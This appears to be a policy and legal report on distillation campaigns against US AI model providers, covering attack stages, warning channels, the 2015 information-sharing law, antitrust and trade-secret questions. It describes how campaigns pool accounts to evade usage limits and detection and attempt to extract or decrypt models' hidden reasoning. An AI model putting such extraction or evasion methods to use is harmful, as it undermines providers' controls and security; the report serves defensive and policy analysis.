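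The agencies matched much of the behaviour to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, modelled it on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of hacking methods. ATLAS divides an attack into stages, including "resource development" (acquiring accounts and proxy servers), "AI model access" (sending the requests) and "exfiltration" (collecting the answers). With this shared vocabulary, two companies can establish that they have seen the same method without showing each other customers' prompts. SecureWorld took the choice of framework as a sign that the government wants companies to treat distillation as hostile activity rather than a business dispute.

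The agencies described four methods that ATLAS does not cover: using pools of premium subscriptions to get around regional and usage limits, routing requests for many models through one central system, automatically removing identifying data, and choosing each route by price and availability. All four are ways to buy access cheaply and without being noticed, rather than to tamper with a model, so a company's billing staff may have better evidence of them than its security team.

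### Why a single account can look ordinary

In February, Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 accounts. That is an average of about 670 per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could easily reach. Anthropic's June figures for operators affiliated with Alibaba cover 45 days and average no more than 26 exchanges per account per day.

Some accounts are much busier than average, and a provider may catch those with a simple usage limit. An operator who learns the limit can stay under it by opening more accounts, but halving the load on each account means doubling their number and obtaining more identities and payment cards. The operator still can't easily hide what the accounts have in common. A customer might send 670 requests about many different things, so when 24,000 accounts each send 670 variations of the same few prompts, they look like a campaign. The provider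 can see this pattern only by comparing accounts.

The same problem arises between companies. Suppose the operator splits the 24,000 accounts equally among four providers, so each sees 6,000 accounts and 4 million exchanges. One provider traces 1,000 of its accounts to a single reseller and closes them. The operator moves the work to the remaining 23,000 and buys replacements. If all four providers had received the reseller's payment trail and network addresses, they could have closed related accounts at the same time, leaving the operator with far fewer accounts to move the work to.

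The agencies therefore recommended that companies compare activity across model providers, cloud platforms and routing services. According to Help Net Security, the indicators worth sharing include network addresses, domain names, third-party services, query volumes and timing patterns. SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not specify who should organise the exchange or what legal protection participants would need.

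### What a company can do about a suspicious account

Closing an account alerts the operator that the provider has noticed, so the agencies suggested ways of making the answers less useful for training. A provider can shorten the reasoning it shows, reach the same correct answer by different routes or vary the style from one answer to the next. A student model learns from regularities, so inconsistent examples teach it less. The provider can also send suspected operators to a weaker model without telling them, or use differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to a model's outputs so that they reveal less about the model. Stronger noise also makes the answers less accurate and less useful for everyone who receives them.

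The agencies accept silent changes even to accounts that a provider merely suspects, which is where legitimate users are most at risk. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to a campaign. Its detection system catches 95 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 22,800 campaign accounts and 99,760 innocent ones, so about four out of five flagged users will have done nothing wrong. Even if the system wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent, nearly a third of flagged users will be innocent. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an offence is rare among a very large number of customers.

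Some of the innocent users are probably doing work that resembles distillation. Companies test models with thousands of similar questions, and academics often distil commercial models for research, as Toner told the Senate. Lawfare found professors, students and hobbyists among the customers of transfer stations. These customers may be breaking the provider's rules by using Claude from China, but most are not training a competing model.

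The agencies recommended that providers tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators when they alter the model those users receive, but a provider first has to know which users they are. Ordinary customers get no such notice, so they have nothing to appeal against. They may also be less likely than distillers to notice the change, since the agencies say that Chinese companies test for countermeasures. Altering answers without notice could therefore do more damage to a small business that runs jobs overnight than to a well-organised campaign. It would be safer to verify the customer's identity or limit the number of requests first, and to alter answers only where several independent signs link an account to a campaign.

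### How warnings reach companies

The government has several channels, and each gives up some detail, speed or reach.

| Channel | Who receives the warning | What it can contain | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public advisory | Everyone, including the accused | General methods, names of companies, signs to look for | Slow to prepare and cautious about detail |
| Closed briefing | Staff with security clearances | Classified background and reasons for an attribution | Engineers without clearances can't use the details |
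| NSA partnership | Companies that agree to take part | Threat intelligence and technical help | The largest developers are likely to benefit most |
| CISA partnership | Members of its joint programme | Current activity, trends, early drafts of publications | CISA has other priorities |
| FBI victim notification | The company under attack | Particular accounts, addresses or dates | Other targets may hear nothing |
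| Proposed AI sharing centre | Its members | Indicators and incident reports | The government has not opened it |

A closed briefing can help executives decide whether to believe an attribution and how much to spend on defence, but it is much less useful for running that defence. Someone who hears a classified network address in a secure room can't enter it into the company's ordinary detection software, so the company still needs an unclassified tearline.

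The NSA partnerships are the newest channel. In NSPM-11, Trump gave defence, energy and intelligence leaders 120 days, ending in October, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced American AI, including from "malicious distillation attacks". The NSA takes part through its AI Security Center, which it set up in 2023. The partnerships are voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* notes. The White House text says they "may" include threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and technical support like that for defence contractors, so a company can have a partnership and still receive no intelligence about distillation.

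CISA's main channel is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings government and private security teams together. In January 2025, before the current dispute over distillation, CISA (2025) released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about threats to AI systems. Its fact sheet lists what partners should share, including trends and publications that haven't been released yet, so a member could in principle start looking for a campaign before the public advisory. But in May the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, said it was giving priority to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Eyes New Working Group to Bolster Critical Infrastructure Defense*. In November, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussion of the new task force had left CISA out.

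FBI notification is the most direct channel. An agent contacts a company that investigators believe is a target, and can often share specific details even if no one there has a security clearance. The FBI may hold back some of what it knows to protect an investigation, and the warning has to reach the right person. In September 2015 an agent phoned the Democratic National Committee about Russian hackers and reached a technician who was not sure the caller really worked for the FBI. In a distillation case, agents would also have to identify every company involved. A request sent to Claude through Amazon's service, for example, concerns both Anthropic and Amazon.

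### The AI information sharing centre

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Banks, hospitals and water utilities already have such centres, where companies in one industry pool warnings and reports of attacks. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director responsible for setting up the AI-ISAC.

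The government does not appear to have opened the information-sharing centre. In February 2026 Andersen described the project as "a pre-decisional memo" with several options and said he knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He also worried about duplicating private groups. In September the agencies did not name a centre for the exchange they recommended. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported that on 12 November the president's AI task force was still discussing progress on national standards for AI developers to share cybersecurity information.

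The government's centre is sometimes confused with a similarly named "AI-ISAC", which a private association at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida launched in October 2025, according to a press release, EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025). The government's centre is also separate from Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the Treasury manages with CISA and the Pentagon, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains. A list of software flaws to repair is of little use to a provider looking for fraudulent customers.

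The delay has encouraged other proposals. IT-ISAC argued for using the existing centres in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, and Hersman (2026) proposed an AI threat fusion centre in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. An existing centre could start sooner because it already has members and procedures. A new one could include the cloud platforms and routing services from the beginning, and their involvement matters more for distillation than for most cyberattacks.

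Any new centre would also need capable sponsors. The Commerce Department's AI centre, now called CAISSI, has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

### Secrecy, delay and the companies outside the circle

Leaving a source out of a report does not always protect the source. If four providers close the same 3,000 accounts an hour after a briefing, the reseller will suspect a leak, and the developer may start using a channel that the NSA can't read. An agency may therefore ask companies to wait, to close accounts gradually or to find their own evidence first, while the campaign continues. Sometimes the agency will reasonably decide that the source is worth more than the model answers a warning could protect, and will never warn the companies.

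Clearances help only a little. A government agency has to sponsor each candidate, and the background investigation can take months. Candidates normally have to be US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. The Department of Homeland Security sponsors clearances for some staff in critical infrastructure, but AI is not a designated sector. Some AI developers may still qualify as information technology companies. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to make AI its own sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Designation would give AI companies access to more federal services, but it would not ensure that every company had a cleared fraud analyst.

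Delay is probably the most serious problem for a public advisory. The agencies traced DeepSeek's campaign to late 2024 but did not publish their account until September 2026. MiniMax needed only a day to switch models, and the reasoning-extraction campaign that OpenAI disclosed peaked over two days in July. A notice quick enough to help in such cases has to be short, unclassified and ready to send before analysts have fully established who is responsible. It can state how sure they are, and a provider can check an account further before closing it. Sanctions need much firmer evidence, so an agency that waits until it can support a penalty will usually be too late to help with detection.

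The companies most likely to receive early warnings need them least. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own investigators and existing contacts in government. A small developer may have neither, and a routing service or cloud reseller may carry a large share of a campaign's traffic without counting as an AI developer. When Anthropic blocks a campaign, the traffic then moves towards companies that received no warning. Advance knowledge of a Chinese competitor's methods is also worth money, and the government would be giving it to only some American companies.

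A good compromise between fairness and secrecy would be to send unclassified AMBER notices to every company that hosts or resells a leading American model and can show that it checks its customers. Sending every notice to everyone would be fair but would ruin the secrecy. The customer checks are necessary because some resellers are part of the campaigns. However, campaigns would also look for small, honest resellers with weak identity checks, and these resellers would have to improve their checks before they could receive the warnings.

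## What AI companies may tell the government and one another

The model provider has the best record of a distillation campaign because it stores the prompts, payment details and network addresses behind each account. Officials and rival providers could use much of this information, but a provider that shares it risks customer lawsuits and trouble with antitrust regulators. A 2015 law removes most of those risks for information about hacking, but it covers only some kinds of distillation and expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

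### How the 2015 sharing law works

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015, when many companies were reluctant to tell anyone how hackers had got into their systems. Its central provision, in the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure" with the government or any other company for a cybersecurity purpose. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so it overrides privacy statutes and other laws that might forbid the disclosure.

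The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify certain features of a threat, including a method of defeating a security control, a weakness in a system and the harm an incident caused. In a distillation case, an indicator might be a reseller's network addresses or the wording of a prompt that extracts hidden reasoning. A defensive measure is a technique that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, such as a rule that flags accounts opened within minutes of one another from the same server. The definition excludes measures that substantially harm someone else's system or data. A provider therefore runs little risk under this exclusion by shortening its answers, but would run a larger legal risk by deliberately feeding a campaign wrong answers to ruin the student model.

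A company that follows the rules gets several legal protections. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for sharing the information. Competitors may exchange indicators without violating antitrust law. Anything the company gives the government is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and keeps its status as a trade secret. Regulators generally can't use it against the company's lawful activities. If outsiders found a way to read the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models, for example, OpenAI could report the method to the government without making it public.

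A company that sends indicators to the government electronically is immune from lawsuits only if it uses a system at the Department of Homeland Security. Follow-up messages and reports to the company's own regulator are exempt from this requirement. An email straight to the NSA may be lawful but does not carry the same immunity. The U.S. Code lets the president approve a second entry point, but not at the Defense Department or the NSA. Both still receive the information, because Homeland Security's system automatically passes it to the agencies listed in the U.S. Code, which also include Commerce, Justice and the Treasury.

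Before sharing an indicator, the company has to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. It can review indicators by hand or with software. It can keep the false name on a campaign account, which is directly related, but has to remove an ordinary person's medical question sent through the same transfer station. A stolen identity is harder to classify, because the name helps other providers find the fraudulent accounts but belongs to a victim.

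Under the law, a company has no duty to share what it knows or to act on a warning, and an agency can't withhold indicators from a company because that company hasn't shared any. The government therefore can't require an AI developer to share its logs in exchange for warnings.

Agencies may use information they receive under the 2015 sharing law only for listed purposes, which include defending systems, identifying the source of a threat, responding to a specific threat of serious economic harm, and prosecuting fraud, identity theft, espionage or the theft of trade secrets. Export controls and sanctions are not on the list. Officials could argue that penalising a Chinese developer responds to serious economic harm, but a company that wants its evidence to support a penalty would do better to submit it separately. The law does not restrict other lawful disclosures, although its protection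 does not cover them.

### Whether distillation counts as a cybersecurity threat

All of this requires a "cybersecurity threat", which the law defines as an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the "security, availability, confidentiality, or integrity" of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes conduct that "solely involves" breaking the terms of service or the licence of a consumer product. Congress was thinking of people who share a password or use a false name on a social network, but many distillation campaigns also begin with someone breaking a provider's terms.

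Suppose a start-up in Singapore opens an account in its own name, pays with its own card and trains a small model on the answers, in breach of the provider's terms. If it uses an ordinary chat subscription, the exclusion almost certainly applies. If it has a business contract for API access, the exclusion may not apply, because such a contract is hardly a "consumer" agreement. But the provider would still have to explain how the customer threatened the system's security by obtaining answers it had paid for. A provider therefore cannot count on the 2015 sharing law in either case.

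It is less clear whether the law covers information about fake accounts. Campaigns use false identities to get past regional blocks and to return after a provider bans them. The law's definition of a "security control" includes management and operational controls as well as technical ones, so an identity check could qualify, and information about how a campaign defeated it would then be an indicator. The word "solely" also supports coverage, since forged documents and stolen payment cards involve more than a breach of terms. But a ban on false names is itself one of the terms, and a control counts only if the company uses it to protect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its system or information. A regional block may exist for commercial or diplomatic reasons instead. The law probably covers a network of thousands of accounts that replaces each one the provider closes, but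 a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise against relying on that interpretation. Providers could strengthen their position by recording, before any dispute, that they check identities partly to protect their models.

Using stolen credentials and bypassing access controls both easily fit the definition. Someone who takes over a customer's account or uses a stolen API key has entered a system without permission. The attempts in July to decrypt OpenAI's hidden reasoning also fit, even if some of the users had opened their accounts honestly, because the attempts were meant to defeat a control that kept information confidential. Fitting the definition does not settle whether the conduct is also a crime.

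A provider often won't know at first which kind of case it has found. The definitions allow for some uncertainty, because a threat is an action that "may" result in harm and a defensive measure can address a suspected threat. But if the suspicious accounts turn out to belong to honest customers who broke a no-training clause, the provider may have to defend its earlier sharing without the law's protection.

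People who want a new law tend to describe the existing cyber law as narrower than it is. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office of his bill, states that no equivalent protection exists for sharing AI threats. That claim is too strong for campaigns that use stolen credentials. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange warnings, is more careful in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI companies need, but that Congress should add distillation explicitly. An explicit definition would help most with campaigns that use fake accounts, which appear in much of the published evidence.

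### The deadline of 11 December

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was still in force on 5 December 2026, with six days left. Congress originally set it to expire on 30 September 2025, and it lapsed during that autumn's government shutdown. An extension then carried it to 30 January 2026 (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026*). It lapsed again for a few days, until President Trump signed a renewal on 3 February. The renewal ran to 30 September and retroactively covered the earlier gap (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill moved the expiry to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

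If the law lapses again, it will still protect what companies shared before the lapse, but a company that shares during the gap will have to guess whether Congress will later make the protection retroactive. Daniel has not seen "too much change" in sharing over the past year, but he suspects the uncertainty has discouraged organisations from starting to share. That could matter more for AI developers, many of which have no established exchange, than for banks that have pooled warnings for decades. A lapse could also affect the software-flaw clearinghouse Gold Eagle. Industry associations told House leaders in a July letter that it depends on the law's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026).

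The House has passed an annual defence bill, H.R. 8800, whose Section 1706 would extend the law through 2035, add a definition of AI and require the government to maintain a way of sharing indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked negotiators on 1 November to keep the section. A definition of AI would not by itself settle whether fake accounts amount to a cybersecurity threat.

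Most members of both parties seem willing to renew the law. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee, has refused to let a long extension through without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. He objects in particular to the Biden administration's contacts with platforms over posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, blames Paul for the delay and has accused him of confusing the law with CISA, an agency with the same initials. Paul's concern is serious, but the 2015 sharing law gives agencies no power to demand that a platform remove a post, and its definition of a threat excludes speech that the First Amendment protects. The need to renew the law gives him leverage, whether or not his amendment belongs in it.

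The defence bill offers a way round his committee, but it has also been delayed. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed, as Democrats objected to military action against Iran and to the bill's cost. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on 3 December the majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards a single package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. Thune hoped to have a text that weekend and votes the following week. It was still uncertain whether the package would include the defence bill, and whether Section 1706 would survive in it.

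The most likely alternative is another short extension. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that a leading House Democrat wanted a funding bill that ran until February, while the White House had suggested 31 March. Earlier funding bills extended the 2015 sharing law, but Congress has to include the extension each time. Either date would extend the law into a Congress in which Democrats control both chambers, as International Business Times UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still* notes. Paul would then lose the committee chair. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored one of his ten-year extensions.

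### What competitors may discuss

Where the 2015 sharing law does not apply, competing companies have to consider the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which restricts agreements between them. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market, as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

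If four model providers exchanged the network addresses of a fraudulent reseller, a court would apply the rule of reason and probably find little to object to, because the addresses reveal nothing about prices or products. If the same four agreed to charge more for high-volume API access because distillers use a lot of it, they would be fixing prices. The legal risk of an agreement not to serve a particular reseller falls between the two. Such an agreement might stop a campaign, but it is also a boycott, and courts have sometimes condemned boycotts by powerful competitors without a full inquiry. It is safer to exchange the facts and let each company decide alone whether to close the accounts.

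The 2015 exemption has similar limits. According to the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, it does not permit boycotts or the exchange of prices, customer lists or plans for future competition. A list of 3,000 fraudulent accounts is presumably not what Congress meant by a customer list, but a list of everyone who buys through a suspicious reseller might be. Providers also have to be careful about timing. A warning that a campaign will probably move to a rival's next model is useful only if it arrives before the release, but competitors should not discuss release dates.

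Antitrust concerns had also arisen over sharing information about hacking. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint statement that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing about cyber threats. They reasoned that technical details of an attack are very different from prices or business plans. However, the statement could not bind private plaintiffs or state authorities, and Congress passed the statutory exemption the next year.

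The position on AI is less clear than it was two years ago. In December 2024 the two agencies withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, saying they no longer reflected the law. The guidelines had described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later chairman of the FTC, voted against withdrawing them. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. RAND, the Mercatus Center and several other research groups urged them to address AI security, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, but by late summer the agencies had issued no guidance on it.

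A company can ask the Justice Department to review a proposed collaboration, or the FTC for an opinion on it. Just Security objects that the answer often takes months. That is too slow for a campaign that peaks over two days, but it should matter less for a standing programme. The companies could ask once for approval of a fixed list of indicators and a rule that each member makes its own decisions, then use the arrangement whenever a campaign appeared.

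### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest AI developers share information through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2025 they agreed to exchange information about threats to their models, weaknesses in them and worrying capabilities. Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, testified that antitrust law had made members careful even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". By his account, one member may be able to tell another what a suspicious pool of accounts looks like, but members have not discussed whether to close such accounts together or how to alter their models' answers.

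CNAS suggested that companies exchange account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Hashing turns a text into a random-looking string of characters. Two companies that hold the same prompt get the same string, so they can find a match without showing each other the prompt. But changing a single word produces a completely different string, and campaigns typically send thousands of variations. Companies would therefore do better to hash the fixed part of a prompt, or to exchange a description of the template. The template reveals more about the campaign than a hash does, but it needn't contain anything from an innocent customer.

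The forum's main weakness is its limited membership. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, is not a member, although the September advisory listed Grok among the models that Chinese companies had distilled. No start-ups or smaller developers belong. The members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run large cloud platforms, but no independent routing services or resellers. If Congress removed every legal doubt, the six members could exchange information more freely, but they still would not see much of the traffic.

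Antitrust law is probably only one reason for their caution. Just Security acknowledges that rivalry and personal animosity also limit cooperation, and the companies have an interest in exaggerating a legal fear that could win them an exemption. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without a new law, although they used only models they had already released. The complaint is still plausible, because a company's lawyers gain little by approving a conversation that might lead to a lawsuit, and even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend against.

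### The proposed safe harbour

A bill introduced in both chambers on 23 July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would give AI companies their own exemption. Democrat Adam Schiff and Republican Jim Banks introduced it in the Senate. Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the House version, H.R. 9914, which went to the Judiciary Committee the same day (FastDemocracy, 2026). Latta had already offered a similar exemption in June as an amendment to the House defence bill. Google supports the Senate bill and expects it to give the industry "clear rules of the road" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

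| | 2015 sharing law | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threats it covers | Cybersecurity threats, but not a mere breach of consumer terms | Distillation or theft by a hostile state or an entity under its control, and other serious AI risks |
| Protection for companies | Bars lawsuits, including antitrust claims, and keeps shared information confidential | Gives a defence against antitrust claims only |
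| Burden of proof | Courts promptly dismiss suits over sharing that follows the rules | The company must prove good faith and an exclusive security purpose |
| Joint limits on releasing a model | No protection | Protects them if the companies notify the Justice Department first |
| Personal data | Companies must remove it if unrelated to the threat | No rule |
| Expiry | 11 December 2026 | None |

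The bill names distillation and describes systematic querying to copy a model's capabilities as unauthorised access, which would remove much of the argument over terms of service. But its main provision on distillation applies only to a "covered nation" (China, Russia, North Korea or Iran) or an entity that such a nation owns, controls or directs. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies, and the September advisory alleged only that Beijing was probably aware of their campaigns. To use this provision, an American company might have to prove that the Chinese state controlled a developer, which the US government has not publicly done. The company could instead argue that a distilled model would help someone build a cyberweapon, but it would have to prove that too. Congress could close the gap by extending the provision to companies based in those countries.

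Another difficulty is that the bill requires an exclusive security purpose and allows no more than an "insubstantial" part of an action to serve other ends. Anthropic has national security reasons for stopping distillation, but it also wants to stop a competitor from selling a cheaper imitation of Claude, as a plaintiff would certainly point out. Companies could keep separate records and let only their security staff see what others send, and the bill requires reasonable internal controls of this kind. They would still bear the burden of proof if someone sued.

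The argument for a safe harbour is that a reseller banned by one provider can easily move to another. Guidance from regulators would reassure companies about federal enforcement, but private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue. A statute could protect companies from all of these actions. It would help small developers most, because they can't afford a lawyer's opinion every time they share information.

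Some supporters want to go further and let companies coordinate releases. If one developer limited a powerful new model to trusted customers while a competitor released an equivalent to everyone, Chinese companies could distil the competitor's model. The two developers could prevent this for a time by agreeing to delay general release. But that agreement would also restrict output, which antitrust law has traditionally treated as one of the most serious things competitors can agree to do.

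The case against a broad exemption is strongest for joint delays. The companies that would agree on a delay already sell most of the leading closed models. Their customers would wait longer for better products, and each company could feel less pressure to improve its models because its main rivals were waiting too. Companies could also agree, in the name of security, to hide more of their models' reasoning or to demand more identification, and researchers and small businesses would then have nowhere to go for better terms. The bill requires companies to notify the Justice Department in writing before a joint delay, but they would not need its approval, and the public could not see the notice. A Just Security article calls abuse highly unlikely. The article comes from people who worked on an earlier proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors.

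A narrower law would be easier to defend. Congress could protect the exchange of technical indicators about distillation now, whether or not a foreign state directs the campaign, and debate joint delays separately. The law would need to let small developers, cloud platforms and routing services take part on the same terms as the largest companies, which would otherwise get information that their smaller competitors lacked.

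### Customers' privacy

Even with an antitrust exemption, the law would still limit what a company may do with its customers' data. The main federal limit is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which Congress wrote for email and early computer storage. The act distinguishes the contents of a communication from records about the customer. For an AI service, the prompts and answers would be contents, while names, network addresses and payment details would be records.

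A provider covered by the act generally can't volunteer contents or records to the government. It may give records, but not contents, to another private company. This act would therefore let Anthropic send a list of suspicious payment details to Google more freely than to the FBI. To compel disclosure, investigators normally need a warrant for contents and a subpoena or court order for records.

The most useful exception permits disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property. A provider could use it to show the FBI the prompts that extracted its hidden reasoning and the accounts that sent them. It would struggle to justify handing over all of a reseller's traffic, since much of it comes from ordinary users. Another exception covers contents that appear to concern a crime, but only if the provider came across them inadvertently, which is hard to claim when an analyst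 has searched the logs for a campaign. The emergency exception requires a danger of death or serious injury, which distillation will rarely involve.

Consent may also permit disclosure. Providers' terms commonly warn that the provider may disclose data to investigate abuse, and a customer who accepts such terms has arguably agreed. The argument is much weaker for someone who reached the model through a transfer station and never saw the terms. In a 2011 case about an Indian citizen's Microsoft email account, a federal appeals court held that this body of law also protects foreigners.

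It is unclear how far the act applies to chatbots. It protects customers of services that carry messages or that store and process data for the public. A model provider processes its customers' text, which fits the second description fairly well. But it may also use the text to train models or detect abuse, and the act protects stored contents less where a provider has permission to use them for other purposes. A provider might also argue that it is the intended recipient of a prompt and so can consent to disclosing it. If courts accepted that argument, customers would have little protection against providers voluntarily disclosing even very personal conversations. Until courts decide, a careful company will assume the act applies.

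The 2015 sharing law overrides these limits for genuine cyber threat indicators, which is one reason its definitions and expiry date matter. But it does not cancel contracts, so Amazon would still be bound by its promise not to show customers' prompts to the companies that made the models. A customer might find it hard, though, to sue over a disclosure that the law protects.

In the earlier invented case, an analyst traced 1,250 accounts to a campaign after a government warning. The provider could send other model companies the reseller's network addresses, the payment trail and the prompt template. It could send the same information through Homeland Security's system, with a few sample prompts if they were necessary to explain the method. It should leave out information about the 50 ordinary customers who used the same payment company, and everything the campaign accounts sent that was unrelated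 to distillation. If officials then wanted the full conversations, they could ask a court for a warrant.

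## Whether distillation breaks existing US law

To get that warrant, investigators would have to convince a judge that someone had probably committed a crime. Theft is one of the harder charges to support, although officials usually describe the crime that way. In July, for example, Kratsios condemned covert distillation "aimed at stealing proprietary U.S. technology", as Johnson reported. Some of the deception that campaigns use to get a model's answers is probably criminal, but merely asking the questions and training on the answers probably isn't. No court has decided either point. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of an American developer suing over a distillation campaign, or of the Justice Department charging anyone for one.

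### Trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue in federal court over the misuse or theft of its trade secrets. The company must prove that it had information whose value came from others not knowing it, that it took reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and that the defendant wrongfully obtained, used or disclosed it. Under the act, "improper means" of obtaining a secret include theft, bribery and misrepresentation, but not reverse engineering, which is studying a product to learn how it works. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes stealing trade secrets a crime, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

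A leading model contains secrets, such as its parameters and the methods its developer used to train it. Stealing the parameters requires copying a file that is probably several terabytes in size, and Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that distillation can't do this. A distillation campaign collects answers, which the provider sells to almost anyone who opens an account. Mainly for this reason, Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, thinks a trade-secret claim over ordinary answers is very unlikely to succeed.

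Developers could reply that the secret is the ability behind the model's answers. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret litigator, sets out this theory in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*. The provider spent billions of dollars on what the model has learned and sells access to the model without releasing it, so on this view a distiller extracts something the provider chose to keep back. But reverse engineering always extracts something the maker kept back. A rival cook can buy a restaurant's dish, taste it and try to make something similar, even if the restaurant keeps its sauce recipe secret.

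The best precedent for the developers is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*. Compulife's software produces life insurance quotes from an encrypted database of rates, and the public can request quotes on its website. Competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days and put them on their own sites. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, held that this could be improper even though each quote was public, because "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could". In 2024 it upheld a judgment against the competitors for about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

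Distillation campaigns also collect far more than any person could, and they use false identities, so a developer's lawyers would cite the case. But each of Compulife's quotes came from rates stored in its database, and with enough quotes the competitors had rebuilt part of it. A model has no stored list of answers, and even 151 million exchanges with Claude would not reveal its parameters. The law firm Proskauer notes that the court focused on how much of the database the competitors had taken. There is no obvious way to measure how much of a model's ability someone has taken. The decision also does not bind courts in California, where the largest AI developers are based, and it has critics. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy described the 2020 ruling as the first from a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand liability for scraping (McCarthy, in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping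 Ruling from Spring*).

Toner raises the narrower possibility that a campaign might recreate a competitor's training data. This would be closer to *Compulife*, because the data exist as a collection that the developer keeps secret. However, the campaign would have to recover material that the developer had used, and most campaigns seem to produce new material of a similar kind.

Hidden reasoning now offers a better claim than either. Sokhansanj wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers could get a model's full non-public reasoning, but he saw no evidence that they could. The independent tests in August and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in September have since provided some evidence. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning and does not sell it, so the company can show that it tried to keep the reasoning secret. A flaw in the encryption would not necessarily defeat the claim.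 The *Compulife* court relied on a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a half-built DuPont chemical plant to learn about a secret process, and the judges in that case did not expect DuPont to put a roof over the building site. OpenAI would still have to show that some attempts to extract the reasoning succeeded, and that the reasoning they exposed was valuable because it was secret. Forty lines of working on a standard maths problem are probably not a trade secret, but a very large collection of reasoning might reveal how OpenAI trains its models to reason.

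False accounts help to prove improper means, because the act lists misrepresentation, but they can't make public information secret. Merely breaking the provider's terms is weaker evidence, because the only breach the act mentions is of a duty to maintain secrecy. Tishler considers it an open question whether a breach of terms can turn lawful reverse engineering into misappropriation. Michael Ng, a lawyer quoted in Kobre & Kim's *Michael Ng featured in IAM Magazine on AI Distillation* (2026), is more optimistic and says providers are "not powerless".

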